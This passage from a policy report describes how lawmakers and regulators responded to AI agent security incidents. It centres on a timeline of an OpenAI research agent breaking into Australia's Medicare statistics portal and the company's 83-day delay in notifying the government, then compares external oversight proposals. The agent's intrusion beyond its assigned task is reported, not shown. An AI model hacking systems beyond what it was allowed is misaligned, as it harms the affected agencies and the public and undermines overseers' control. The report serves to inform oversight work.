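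Casar similarly criticised OpenAI in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) for the limited scope of its investigation into the Hugging Face attack and its failure to release logs. He gave both companies until 15 September to respond. Neither appears to have published a further reply, though Anthropic has since released the transcript of one of its incidents. Calvin also claims that Anthropic walked back a letter to Congress that had attributed the incidents to misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, but it is unclear whether he means the reply to Casar.

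A letter from individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to answer. Hearings could put more pressure on executives, but Casar's party does not control the House. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* reports that 19 members asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to arrange hearings with both chief executives, and that his spokesman had not responded. Bills have been just as slow. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require companies to report critical safety incidents, according to the trade outlet CFO Dive. Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents* reports that a proposal for independent security audits of the most powerful models had not moved forward by August.

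### The 83 days before Australia heard

In June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

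| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after a review of old runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
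| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials know | 92 |

The breach went undetected for 54 days, and OpenAI then knew about it for another 29 before the Australian government heard. A better monitor would not have shortened that second delay, because someone had to decide to tell the government. OpenAI does not appear to have named the person responsible for that decision.

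The starting point of the clock would have made a large difference. No AI reporting law applied to the breach in Australia, but other jurisdictions' deadlines show how late the email would have been under different rules:

| Hypothetical rule | Report due | Delay of the 10 September email |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days from the breach | 4 July | 68 days |
| 15 days from OpenAI's written record | 27 August | 14 days |
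| 72 hours from OpenAI's written record | 15 August | 26 days |

OpenAI sent the email to an address the agency uses for security tips from the public, and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. Officials then took another week to inform the people who coordinate Australia's response to cyber incidents. A duty to report would therefore need to specify both a deadline and a recipient who is on call.

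In October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The company admitted that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes Kwon as saying the lesson was that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He said OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. He also supported mandatory reporting of breaches.

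The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the privacy consequences minor. But for those 29 days, Services Australia had a vulnerability that OpenAI knew about and the agency did not, and other attackers could have found it.

### Outside checks since September

Four proposals would give outsiders a regular role, so that they would not have to rely on letters and apologies.

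| Check | What it can reveal | Main weakness | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | How staff handle alerts as they arrive | They depend on the company for access | Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to admit them |
| Auditors | Whether records meet a written standard | No accepted standard for human review of AI | Mostly voluntary |
| White House accord | Whatever the companies' own controls and auditors examine | No legal force | Six companies signed in September |
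| Mandatory notice | Incidents that the company has noticed | Unread evidence | In force in California and the EU, planned in Australia |

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within a company for a long period with access similar to an employee's. They could watch a reviewer close a case and ask why, which nobody can do from a published report. Exercises by METR and Redwood Research have shown that companies can give outsiders this sort of access, but the exercises lasted only three weeks and mostly tested the AI systems. An evaluator who stays for a year may come to see the reviewers as colleagues, and a company that can end the arrangement has some influence over what the evaluator writes. Fixed terms and a right to publish would help with both problems.

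An auditor is more distant and usually works after the event. She can check whether staff followed a procedure, for example by comparing 200 closed cases with the company's rules for closing them. If those rules are poor, she may find that staff followed a bad process perfectly. GovAI's proposed figures on coverage, detection and delay would give auditors something more meaningful to verify.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The committee could let reviewers bypass their managers if it hears from them directly. But nobody can enforce the accord in court, and no company appears to have published an audit under it. No embedded evaluator appears to have published findings since the September pledges either.

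Australia has moved further towards binding rules. On 10 November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review and announced an AI safety regulator. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AI companies would have to report hacks, but *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the review only recommends that officials consider reporting requirements and does not set a rule or a start date. The government wants to introduce legislation in 2027.

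The review also raises the possibility of a criminal offence. According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing The Guardian, a developer could be liable if its model carried out harmful actions that the developer had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. That would make it harder for the developer to pass the blame to whoever closed the last alert. Courts would have to decide what counts as reasonable, and a company that had measured its reviewers' miss rate and done nothing about it would be in a weak position. That could discourage companies from measuring it, unless courts also treat not measuring it as unreasonable.

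A parliamentary committee has proposed a way to make reporting less risky for companies. According to *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary of the committee's 46 recommendations by the law firm Piper Alderman, regulators could not impose penalties based on what companies must tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise what they found. The committee also wants embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", and would let companies that train their models abroad meet this requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. That option would matter in a case like the Medicare breach, where the transcripts, the monitors and the people who read them were all outside Australia.
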